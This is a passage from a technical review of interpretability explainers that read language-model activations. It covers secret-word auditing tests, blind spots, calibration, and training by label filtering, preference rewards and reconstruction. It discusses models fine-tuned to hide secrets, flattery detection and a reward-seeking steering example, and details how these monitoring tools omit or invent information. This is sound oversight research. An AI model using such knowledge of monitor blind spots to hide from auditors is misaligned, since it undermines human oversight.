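Pepper and colleagues also tested whether explainers can find information that a model uses but never writes. Given the prompt "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B answers "Athens", but neither the prompt nor the answer contains the name Plato, who connects the two. If the model works out the answer in two steps, its activations should represent Plato at some point.

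The test used 500 such prompts. The model could answer each one immediately and could also name the intermediate entity when asked directly. The explainer described the activations ten times at each combination of 32 layers and 20 token positions, producing 6,400 descriptions per prompt and 3.2 million in total. A prompt counted as a success if any of its descriptions contained the entity's name.

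| Adapter | Prompts with at least one success | Descriptions that name the entity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.4% | about 0.4% |
| Trained on feature labels | 66.4% | 0.71% |
| Trained on Wikipedia topics | 91.0% | 4.26% |

The last column includes only prompts on which both the untrained method and the trained adapter succeeded. The widely quoted 91 percent comes from an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, not feature labels. The adapter trained on feature labels did only moderately better than the untrained method, and it often described the current token instead of the broader meaning. Pepper and colleagues point out that many features respond to particular tokens, so training on their labels taught the adapter to describe tokens. This happened even though the labels were not wrong.

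A single success in 6,400 descriptions is weak evidence that the activations contained the entity. If an explainer produced a given name by chance once in 10,000 descriptions, it would succeed on 47 percent of the prompts. An adapter trained on encyclopedia topics may be especially likely to produce famous names. A description such as "Plato's *Republic*" would also count as a success, even if the activation represented only the book and the explainer supplied the author from its own knowledge. The Wikipedia adapter's much higher share of successful descriptions is harder to attribute to chance, but it may also have supplied names from its own knowledge.

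The low rate per description does not establish that the explainer reports one of many true facts at random, though it is close to what theory predicts for such an explainer. If Plato were one of 80 equally likely labels, 1.25 percent of descriptions would mention him, and the adapter trained on feature labels reached 0.71 percent. But this rate is averaged over all layers and positions, including many where the model could not yet have identified the entity. It could mean that 57 percent of locations contain the entity and the explainer names it 1.25 percent of the time there, or that only 0.71 percent of locations contain it and the explainer always names it there.

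Detailed results for one prompt support the second kind of pattern, at least for the Wikipedia adapter. The prompt was about the birthplace of the poet who wrote *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair*. On their project page, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) show how many of the ten descriptions generated at each combination of layer and position named Pablo Neruda. None did at about three quarters of the 832 combinations, and nine or ten did at about 5 percent. At the marker that begins the assistant's turn, all ten named him at every layer from 14 to 26. The average rate across all combinations was only 12 percent.

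Samples can agree perfectly at one location and not at all at the next, and an average over locations hides this difference. A random choice among 80 equally likely labels would almost never produce the same name ten times in a row. Such agreement doesn't refute the theory, because the Wikipedia adapter never learned to choose among the labels of different features. All the descriptions of a training vector were about the same topic, so the optimal response is to name that topic every time.

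The adapter trained on feature labels is a closer case, but it learned from isolated features, and its published rates are averages over locations. To test the prediction, researchers would need to sample many descriptions at a single location and compare them with the features active there. Ten mentions of Neruda show that the explainer reliably reports one fact about an activation, but it could still be leaving out everything else in that activation.

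## Omissions and disagreements when explainers read whole activations

Readers can't see what an explainer's output leaves out. When an explainer describes a whole activation badly, there are four likely causes: its training labels were incomplete, its training labels were wrong, it answered from its own knowledge as a language model, or the activation doesn't contain the information. Better labels won't help in the last case.

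To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know at least one thing that the activation contains. Many use the secret-word task. They fine-tune a subject model to hint at a word such as "moon" without writing it, then give an explainer the model's activations and ask for the word. Most explainers in these tests are Activation Oracles, which are trained to produce answers and passages instead of feature labels. Those training targets can also be incomplete or wrong.

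### Vague and invented answers

The most common complaint about the released Activation Oracles is that they are vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues list invented details as the other main problem and blame both problems partly on LatentQA's training questions. These ask about details of a complicated prompt, and the activations often don't contain the answers. The explainer has to answer anyway, so at best it learns which answers are typical and guesses among them.

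To avoid this, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that the activations of the first part could plausibly answer. Replacing only the LatentQA data with these questions raised the explainer's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and made its answers more specific. This fits their diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because the improvement could also come from training on the subject model's own writing or from having a newer model write the questions.

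In other cases, the explainer received too little information. When asked why the model Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Because the oracle was the same both times, much of the information it needed was probably spread across earlier tokens.

An explainer can also have the information but fail to use it in its answer. Oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which made one oracle right only 50 percent of the time on a test of whether a model was flattering its user. But when Bauer and colleagues compared the scores that the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No", a randomly chosen flattering example had a higher score for "Yes" than a randomly chosen honest one 83 percent of the time (a measure called AUROC, for which guessing would give 50 percent).

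Finally, the explainer may give the activation too little weight. Injecting the activation more strongly raised a score for avoiding invented details from 79 to 85 percent. Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models rarely give one token as much weight as this task requires, and that a stronger signal helps counteract this tendency.

### Answers from the text or from the explainer's own knowledge

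Suppose a subject model processes the text "the United States" and an explainer correctly outputs that the currency is the dollar. The activation may represent the dollar, or the explainer may have recovered the country's name from the activation and supplied the currency itself.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with similar questions about currencies, athletes' sports and other facts. An explainer trained with LatentQA's method answered 64 percent correctly from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The ordinary Llama model, given the input text instead of activations, also answered 64 percent correctly. With Ministral-8B, the ordinary model answered 68 percent correctly from the text, and the explainer answered 61 percent correctly.

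They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model, whose average accuracy was again 64 percent. An explainer could therefore do well on these questions by reconstructing the input and answering from general knowledge.

A harder test used facts that only the subject model had learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained subject models on three sets of biographies of invented people, then asked explainers about each person's country, favorite food and four other attributes. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA explainer's accuracy was 33 percent when the attributes fitted the stereotypes that a name suggests, 3.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and zero when both the names and the attributes were made up. When the explainers read activations from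 a model trained on the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned.

The zero is harder to interpret than the stereotyped answers because the activations came from the subject model's first 15 layers. The model had learned the made-up facts, but they may not have been available in those layers.

A reversed test avoids this difficulty. The researchers trained the explainer, but not the subject model, on made-up facts, so an explainer that reported only what the activations contained should have scored zero. The explainer averaged 27 percent, slightly more than the 24 percent it scored when both models had learned the facts. Chance accounts for part of both scores because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the explainer still clearly gave answers that the subject model had not learned.

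Later work shows that explainers can also read information that is not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues asked their oracle to name the secret word from prompts that don't contain it. It succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Torrielli and colleagues point out that, without activations, the explainer's input is the same for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most 5 percent of the time, and all four oracles they tested did much better. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar control, in which models with different secrets receive the same text.

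The two sets of results are compatible. In training, the input text and general knowledge are usually enough to predict the answer, so training does little to teach an explainer to read facts stored only in the subject model. The explainer may still pick up some of this ability, but not reliably. Torrielli and colleagues note that oracles still get few of the invented biographies right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) argues that fine-tuned secrets are the only case in which reading activations can reveal more than reading the conversation. If so, a correct answer about an ordinary prompt is weak evidence that an explainer has read anything beyond the text.

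Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also found that explainers mostly failed on another model's activations. Ministral's accuracy was between 0 and 20 percent on each kind of question when it described Llama's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports much better results with an adapter trained for each subject model. In its tests, the adapter supplied the factual evidence, while training the language model mainly improved how that model carried out the task.

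### A concept that an explainer stops reporting

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an explainer on activations from the model it will audit can make the explainer worse at reporting what is distinctive about that model.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy, and one on activations from the ordinary model. All the oracles started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B and had the same training texts, questions and answers, so they differed only in which model supplied the activations. The table shows how often the oracles named the secret word of models trained to give helpful hints.

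| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Training an oracle on any secret-keeping model made it somewhat worse at reading the secret word, but training it on a model with the same secret made it much worse. The activations must still have contained the word, because the oracle trained on the ordinary model could read it from them. With models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller.

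Incomplete training answers are a likely cause. If the leaf model carries a trace of "leaf" in nearly every activation, but the training answers mention leaves only when the text does, the trace doesn't help to predict the answers. The oracle then learns to treat it as background. In a simplified linear version, the oracle's score for "leaf" is

s = w · (x − x̄)

where x is the activation, x̄ is the average training activation and w is the direction that represents leaves. Suppose that learning the secret adds a vector δ to every activation of the leaf model. For an oracle trained on the ordinary model, x̄ doesn't include δ, so the secret raises the score by w · δ. For an oracle trained on the leaf model, x̄ already includes δ, and the two cancel out. This explanation predicts that the oracle would report "leaf" again if researchers made δ stronger than it was in training. It also requires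 the secret to leave a trace on ordinary text. Simple classifiers, known as probes, could tell the models apart even on unrelated prompts, but they may have recognized each model by something other than its secret.

Bersia and Gaintseva also used probes to look for the secret word in the oracles' internal states. The probes identified it from hints about 93 percent of the time, even in oracles that failed to name it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the probes used internal states averaged over the words of the oracle's own answer. If an oracle always answers "tree" for the leaf model, a probe can identify the model from "tree". The probes were 98 percent accurate by layer 4, although the activations didn't enter the oracle until layer 18.

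Bersia and Gaintseva obtained better evidence by switching off the oracles' trained changes in layers 18 to 23, which raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on the word. The information had therefore reached the oracle, and training had changed how the oracle used it.

The oracles' probabilities gave little indication of the problem. On hints from the leaf model, the leaf oracle assigned an average probability of 86 percent to its top answer but only 28 percent to "leaf". The oracle trained on the ordinary model assigned 80 percent to its top answer and 63 percent to "leaf".

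Another test used a subject model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". The table shows the average probability that each oracle assigned to each word when the subject model was giving hints.

| Oracle trained on | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| The leaf model | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| The moon model | 6.9% | 14.3% |

Bersia and Gaintseva write that the moon oracle gives "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but in their reported numbers "moon" has the higher probability. The comparison with the first row still supports a blind spot, because each oracle's probability drops proportionally most for the word in its own training activations. For example, the leaf oracle's probability drops by about 82 percent for "leaf" and 25 percent for "moon".

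All these experiments used one base model, five words and artificial secrets. But real models also have traits present in almost every activation, such as the persona of a helpful assistant. An explainer whose training answers never mention such a trait might learn to ignore it in the same way.

### Agreement over twenty samples

An optimal explainer trained on randomly drawn labels should give different true answers to the same open question. Yet many researchers treat disagreement as a sign of error. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether it is a sign of error, and also tested four other ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. They used four oracles, based on models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and asked each one 6,000 secret-word questions.

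The table gives the range across the four oracles. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an oracle that is 80 percent confident and right 80 percent of the time has an error of zero. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Source of the confidence estimate | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
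| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement over twenty samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Choice among the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles write are useless. One oracle wrote "100" for almost every answer. Agreement, the share of the twenty samples that give the most common answer, is much more informative. In one example, the oracle gave 100 percent confidence for both a correct and an incorrect answer, while agreement was 75 percent for the correct answer and 10 percent for the incorrect one.

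Agreement among samples depends on the sampling temperature, which controls their randomness. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, the calibration error was 0.61 at temperature 0.3 and 0.18 at temperature 1, while accuracy stayed at 22 percent. Lowering the temperature made the samples agree more without making them more accurate, as theory predicts. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

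Bauer and colleagues filter their oracle's answers by agreement between samples. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time without the filter. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 percent of the questions still had an answer. By these figures, the filter removed about 60 percent of the correct answers.

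Agreement works on this task because each question has only one right answer. A request to describe everything in an activation can have many. If an explainer perfectly learned 80 equally likely true labels, the most common label would usually appear only twice in twenty samples. Agreement would be 10 percent, the same as for the wrong answer in the earlier example, even though every sample would be true. The calibration study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that correct descriptions can disagree.

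The model with two secrets comes closer to a test. Given the probabilities from the oracle trained on the ordinary model, twenty samples would contain "moon" about six times and "leaf" about once. Both words are true secrets, but a filter based on agreement would drop "leaf" first. However, the subject model may have represented mostly the moon when it gave its hints, so the difference doesn't establish that the activation contained both facts and the oracle reported one over the other.

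When the oracles answer freely, they leave out information that they reveal when choosing among 20 words. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and were instead "secret", "password", "yes" or blank. When Torrielli and colleagues had the oracles score the 20 words on the same questions, the correct word came first 32 to 48 percent of the time. It also came first in about a quarter of the cases where none of the twenty sampled answers had named it. The researchers explain that generic words take some of the probability from the right answer. Sampling more answers is therefore a slow way to recover the information an explainer has, but scoring candidates requires a list, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have.

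### Generic words without feature labels

Explainers that weren't trained on feature labels also produce generic words. In natural language autoencoders, one model describes an activation, and training rewards it when a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied such systems to the differences between the activations of secret-keeping models and those of the original model. For most models, the right secret word appeared far more often than the other 19 secret words. But with Qwen2.5-7B, the word "book" appeared in 40 percent of the outputs for models with other secrets. The study counted an output if any of four samples contained the word, so if the samples were independent, about 12 percent of single samples contained it. Finding "book" in the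 outputs for the model whose secret was "book" is therefore weak evidence that the system detected the secret.

One possible cause is the explainer's habits as a language model. Another is that all the secret-keeping models learned the same word game, so their activation differences may share a component that the explainer describes as "book". The differences are also unlike the whole activations the explainer was trained on. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing each description with descriptions of other fine-tuned models to reveal words common to all of them.

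The researchers also found signs of omission. At most token positions where the descriptions revealed the secret word, they seldom mentioned that the model was hiding something, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that a dominant concept may crowd out others because the descriptions are short. Many descriptions also began with the style of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned its subject only in passing, so a judge often missed the subject.

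Reconstruction doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. For example, if "a book about winter" always leads the second model to rebuild the right vector, training rewards the phrase even if the activation has nothing to do with books. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these systems make false claims about the input text at a rate that doesn't fall with more training. Incomplete and invented descriptions are common enough in both kinds of explainer that Zhao and colleagues use preference training to reduce them.

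### Separating label errors from other causes

Few of these failures can be traced to labels with any certainty.

| Observation | Most likely cause | Could faulty training labels also explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses about details of a prompt | Information absent from the activation | Yes, since training on unanswerable questions teaches guessing |
| Poor answers from a single activation | Information absent from the activation | Partly, if training included too few examples of this kind |
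| Stereotyped facts about invented people | The explainer's own knowledge | Yes, if general knowledge was enough to predict the training answers |
| A blind spot for a constant secret | Incomplete labels | Already the main explanation, but nobody has tested it by adding the missing labels |
| "Secret" or "password" as the secret word | The explainer's language prior | Yes, if generic answers were common in training |
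| "Book" for unrelated models | The language prior or a shared component | Not feature labels, because the system didn't learn from any |

Wrong labels are not the leading explanation for any of these failures, but that may only be because no study has varied how many labels were wrong while keeping everything else the same. Bersia and Gaintseva came closest to a controlled test, but they changed the activations and kept the training answers fixed. Measuring the effect of labels would require changing only the answers.

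Researchers could fine-tune many subject models to keep four secret words each, chosen from a list of twenty, and record activations while all the models read the same neutral text. Because the text would be identical, an explainer could not infer the words from the input. A probe tested on models held out from its training would show which of the words an activation contained.

The researchers would then train several explainers from the same starting weights on the same activations, changing only the labels. One explainer would learn from complete lists of the four words, and another from one true word drawn at random. A third would also learn from random draws, but one of the twenty words would never appear in its labels. Two more would learn from labels that are wrong 40 percent of the time. The wrong labels would vary for one of these explainers, while the other would always get the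 same generic word as the wrong label. Repeating the third version with different words left out would show whether some words are harder to read.

| Cause of a failure | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Incomplete labels | The probe finds the word, but only explainers whose labels included it report it |
| Wrong labels | The false word appears mainly in the outputs of explainers trained on it |
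| The explainer's language prior | All the explainers make the same error, even with activations from models that have other secrets |
| Information absent from the activation | Neither the probe nor any explainer finds the word |

A description can include both a real secret and an invented one, so judges would have to check each claim separately, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does for natural language autoencoders.

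The same experiment would test whether an explainer's answers can disagree when all of them are correct. An ideal explainer trained on labels that each name one of the four secret words at random would give each word a quarter of the time. In twenty samples, it would almost always name all four, and the most common word would make up only a little over a third of the answers. If every answer were true and agreement were that low, the disagreement would come from the number of facts in the activation, not from errors by the explainer.

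## Trials of corrections in interpretability

Researchers who train explainers have mostly tried to improve the labels or replace them with another training signal, rather than correct the loss for missing or wrong labels. Improving or replacing the labels removes some errors but often adds others.

### Discarding doubtful labels

Before training their explainer, Meng and colleagues hand-checked 200 features chosen at random from a dictionary of about 262,000 for the language model Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Another 22 had a clear pattern but a wrong Neuronpedia label. Only 23, or 11.5 percent, had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

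A language model filters their labels in two stages. In the first, it reads a label and up to 12 of the feature's strongest examples. The feature passes if the model rates both the consistency of the examples and the specificity of the label at least 3 out of 5, and finds that the label fits at least 75 percent of the examples. The second stage uses up to eight examples and requires ratings of at least 4 and a fit of at least 87.5 percent, or seven out of eight.

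Meng and colleagues give no overall pass rate, but the sizes of their training sets let us estimate its range. They reserved 2,200 features for testing and trained on up to 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 others, depending on how many had passed. At layer 31 they had enough for only 12,000, so between 5 and 10 percent of the dictionary must have passed. At layer 16 they had enough for 48,000, so at least 19 percent passed.

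The explainer trained on 48,000 labels from layer 16 matched the reference label for 52 percent of held-out features, compared with 1.6 percent for the untrained model. The best result at layer 53 was 27 percent. The scoring was lenient, because the judge also accepted descriptions broader or narrower than the label. These results don't show whether filtering helped, since Meng and colleagues did not train an explainer on unfiltered labels and their test features had also passed the filter.

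The hand check suggests that filtering mostly removes difficult features. A perfect filter would discard 177 of the 200 features, 155 because their pattern is unclear and only 22 because their label is wrong. Some of the 155 may have no describable meaning. Others may be polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things), and the judge is instructed to reject these.

After filtering, nearly every training label names one clear concept, so the explainer is rarely trained to list several meanings or to describe a pattern as unclear. Given a polysemantic feature, it will probably name a single concept as fluently as usual. The test sets can't reveal this error because they exclude such features.

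Losing coverage would be more serious when training on whole activations. If 10 percent of features keep their labels and the active features are typical of the dictionary, only 8 of 80 active features have a label. The other 72 never appear in the training targets, so reweighting cannot restore them.

Which kinds of features lose their labels seems to matter more than how many labels are discarded. Cutting the training labels from 48,000 to 12,000 lowered the match with reference labels only from 52 to 48 percent, and with 1,500 training labels the match was still 36 percent.

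Filtering can also miss labels that omit a feature's weaker uses, because the judge sees only the feature's strongest examples. For example, the "buffer" feature could keep its narrow label because "Buffy" doesn't appear among its strongest examples.

### Rewriting labels

Correcting the 22 wrong labels in the hand check would have nearly doubled the number of usable features, from 23 to 45. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of correction. GPT-5 reads ten of a feature's strongest examples and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, and the program measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another text. Finally, GPT-5 combines the accepted explanations into one label, which can describe several meanings.

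One Neuronpedia label described a feature as responding to English contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate in tests with "won't" and "don't", and the final label limited it to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's on four layers in each of three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, the generation score was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 for the new ones. Accuracy at predicting activations on held-out text rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. One would expect this difference if some of the new labels describe a reliable trigger but leave out other uses. The comparison covered only ten features per layer, and they did not train an explainer on the new labels.

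Rewriting keeps polysemantic features in the dataset, a clear advantage over filtering, but it requires many language model calls for each feature.

### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

He and colleagues use a similar test to train the explainer itself. They first use supervised training on 10,000 to 40,000 Neuronpedia labels per layer. The explainer then writes six descriptions for each of 5,000 to 10,000 other features. Another language model writes four texts to fit each description, and the description's score is the strongest activation that any of them produces.

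The program keeps a feature only if its best description activates it strongly enough and the six scores differ sufficiently. It pairs the best description with a rejected one, usually the highest-scoring alternative that is at least 15 percent worse. Training then uses direct preference optimization, a method that learns from such pairs. Write p for the explainer's probability of a description, p₀ for its probability before this stage, y₊ for the preferred description and y₋ for the rejected one. The loss is

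L = −log σ( β [ log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)) ] )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β controls how closely the explainer stays to its starting point. Before training, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred description and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. He and colleagues run two rounds, and the explainer from the first round writes the descriptions for the second.

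In principle, training on preference pairs can correct errors that many labels share. Cross-entropy training teaches the explainer to produce "narrative text" as often as it appears in the labels, while a preference pair favors whichever description activates the feature, even if it was rare in the labels. But the explainer must first produce the right description. The chance that at least one of six samples is right is 95 percent if the explainer produces the right description 40 percent of the time, but only 6 percent if it does so 1 percent of the time.

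The table shows generation scores on held-out features. A text counts as a success only if it activates the feature at more than half of the feature's recorded maximum activation.

| Subject model and layer | Default Neuronpedia labels | Better of GPT-5 and Claude labels | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
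| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

The explainer learned from the labels whose scores are in the first column, and it scored much higher than those labels in every case. Most of the gain came from the feedback. On layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the explainer with only supervised training did worst, and the first round of preference training raised its generation score by 26 percent.

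The explainer also gives unrelated features similar descriptions less often than Neuronpedia does. He and colleagues took the 10 percent of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many were also among the 10 percent with the most similar descriptions. If descriptions were unrelated to directions, 10 percent of these pairs would be. The figure was 15.9 percent for Neuronpedia's labels and 3.7 percent for the explainer. Neuronpedia's above-chance rate is consistent with the problem of generic labels.

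But the reward favors narrow descriptions. It depends on the strongest activation, so a description needs to name only one reliable trigger. For the "buffer" feature, a description that never mentions "Buffy" could get the highest reward. The reward may also fail to penalize false additions if the texts still contain the trigger.

An experiment by He and colleagues supports this concern. When they increased the number of candidates per feature from 2 to 10, the generation score rose, but the score for describing the feature's effect on the model's output fell. They conclude that selecting for maximum activation makes descriptions less complete. Like filtering, the method also removes difficult cases from training, because it discards features that no candidate activates strongly.

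### Rewarding text that answers questions

Zhao and colleagues' method, AVPO, applies preference training to whole activations. It starts with supervised training, which weights every word equally, on about 166,000 source texts. It then samples eight reconstructions of each text and scores them.

Each text has one question about its gist and one about a detail. A separate language model answers them using only the reconstruction, and a judge grades the answers. A third score measures how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the source. The reward weights the three scores at 35, 35 and 30 percent, and preference training then favors reconstructions with higher rewards.

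The table shows results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

| Explainer | Gist | Detail | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.45 | 0.53 | not measured |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised only | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four preference rounds | 0.59 | 0.62 | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised only | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
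| Qwen3-4B, four preference rounds | 0.63 | 0.62 | 37% |

Up to 56 percent of the outputs were repetitive with activations from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The outputs also became longer, growing from 27 to 49 words for the Llama explainer. Different activations still almost never produced identical texts, so the explainer did not give every activation the same generic description. The outputs are probably repetitive because the reward barely penalizes repetition, since a text can repeat the same information several times and still answer both questions.

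Training on good examples alone did not produce these gains. In a smaller experiment, Zhao and colleagues continued supervised training on only the preferred reconstructions. The gist score rose from 0.254 to 0.257, whereas one round of preference training, in which the explainer learns by comparing good and bad outputs, raised it to 0.334 with the same reward.

The same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied both the rewards and the main test scores, so part of the improvement may be specific to that model's judgments. Results with a different judge were more mixed. On harmful requests, the score for recovering the user's intent rose from 0.64 to 0.77. On summaries of medical notes, accuracy about the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 percent, the same as guessing without context. The share of ages correct to within two years fell from 49 to 27 percent.

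The activations had not changed, and the supervised explainer could still identify the patient's sex from them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rewards rarely involved such facts. Training on the preference rewards therefore introduced a new omission, although the rewards were meant to make the explainer's output more complete.

Earlier explainers made up a patient's name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent after preference training. But the supervised version did so in only 6 percent of cases before preference training, so most of the improvement came from reconstructing text instead of answering questions directly.

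### Rewarding text that rebuilds the activation

Natural language autoencoders replace labels with a different test of completeness. They consist of two copies of the subject model: a verbalizer, which describes an activation h in a text z, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds it as ĥ(z). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the squared error

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a similar method, cycle-consistent activation oracles.

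This objective rewards a text for including more than one fact. A text that names both warfare and winter should allow a more accurate reconstruction than a text that names only one. By contrast, an ideal explainer trained with sampled labels names one of 80 features at a time.

However, the reward is very uneven. If feature directions are at right angles, the average activation is zero and the reconstructor recovers exactly the features the text names, each feature counts in proportion to the square of its strength, as with the simulator score. In the earlier example with strengths of 20, 5 and 0.5, naming only the strongest feature explains 62 percent of the variance, and naming the top ten explains 97 percent. Each of the seventy weak features adds 0.04 percent. The reward therefore does little to train the verbalizer to mention them, although an auditor might be looking for one of them.

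The trained systems explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance. In this simplified example, a text could reach that range while naming only one of 80 active features. Real descriptions contain four or five passages and probably cover more, but the score alone doesn't measure what fraction of the active features they name.

An auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about coverage. They gave AI agents a model with dozens of trained quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and asked them to find the quirks and their common cause. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the cause without access to the training data, which agents with other tools did not reliably do. However, the agents with the autoencoder did not find significantly more of the individual quirks than the other agents.

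### How label bias returns

Natural language autoencoders don't use feature labels, but their training still starts with machine-written text. Untrained copies of the subject model produced nonsense when given activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text up to a given token and describe the four or five features that would be most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to turn the summaries into activations.

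This warm start explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that it "inevitably introduces unknown biases", which they did not study carefully. The style of the summaries persists through later training.

Biases in content can persist too, because training penalizes the verbalizer for moving far from its warm start. If p₀(z) is the starting probability of a text, r(z) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best probability for a fixed reconstructor is proportional to

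p₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

When two texts have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the warm start makes "military history" nine times as likely as "retreats of any kind", and both lead to equally good reconstructions, "military history" remains nine times as likely. A text with a starting probability of zero can never appear.

The reconstructor can make such an error more stable. If the summaries always describe activations about retreat as "military history", the reconstructor learns to turn that phrase into an activation about retreat. The wrong description then gets a high reward because both models have learned the same mistake.

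Later training can still change the content of the descriptions. On most of the tests, the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models seem to communicate mostly through the meaning of the text rather than through a private code.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

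In their October 2026 criticism of natural language autoencoders, Šekrst and Geld imagine a description in which a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to locate the activation, the second can be false without making the reconstruction worse.

A claim about what the activation does affects the score if its words move the reconstructed vector. But the score depends on where the vector moves, so a false claim can score as high as a true one with similar wording.

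Šekrst and Geld support this with results from the original experiments, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured the loss in reconstruction. Deleting true claims caused the greatest loss on average, followed by false claims related to the text and then unrelated false claims. A score that measures closeness to the right content would produce this order. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records made a false claim that was close to the truth by naming a specific source that the passage doesn't mention.

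The original experiments also provide some evidence against the criticism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's activation as it composed a couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme as predicted about half the time. In another case, replacing "reward" with "penalty" made a model more likely to follow a request it had been ignoring to get a reward.

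Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection, but object that the evidence comes from steering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. They propose a routine check based on the same method. An auditor would edit a claim about what an activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and test the claim against the model's behavior. The auditor would also report claims about what an activation does separately from claims that only identify it.

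The criticism is strongest for claims about causes and purposes, and matters less for a claim such as "the text is about winter", which a reader can check against the input. It also suggests that reconstruction won't reliably repair labels that omit a feature's effects. If "business competition" already identifies the feature that promotes words about war, adding "war" to the description may not improve the reconstruction.

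### Returning a set of concepts

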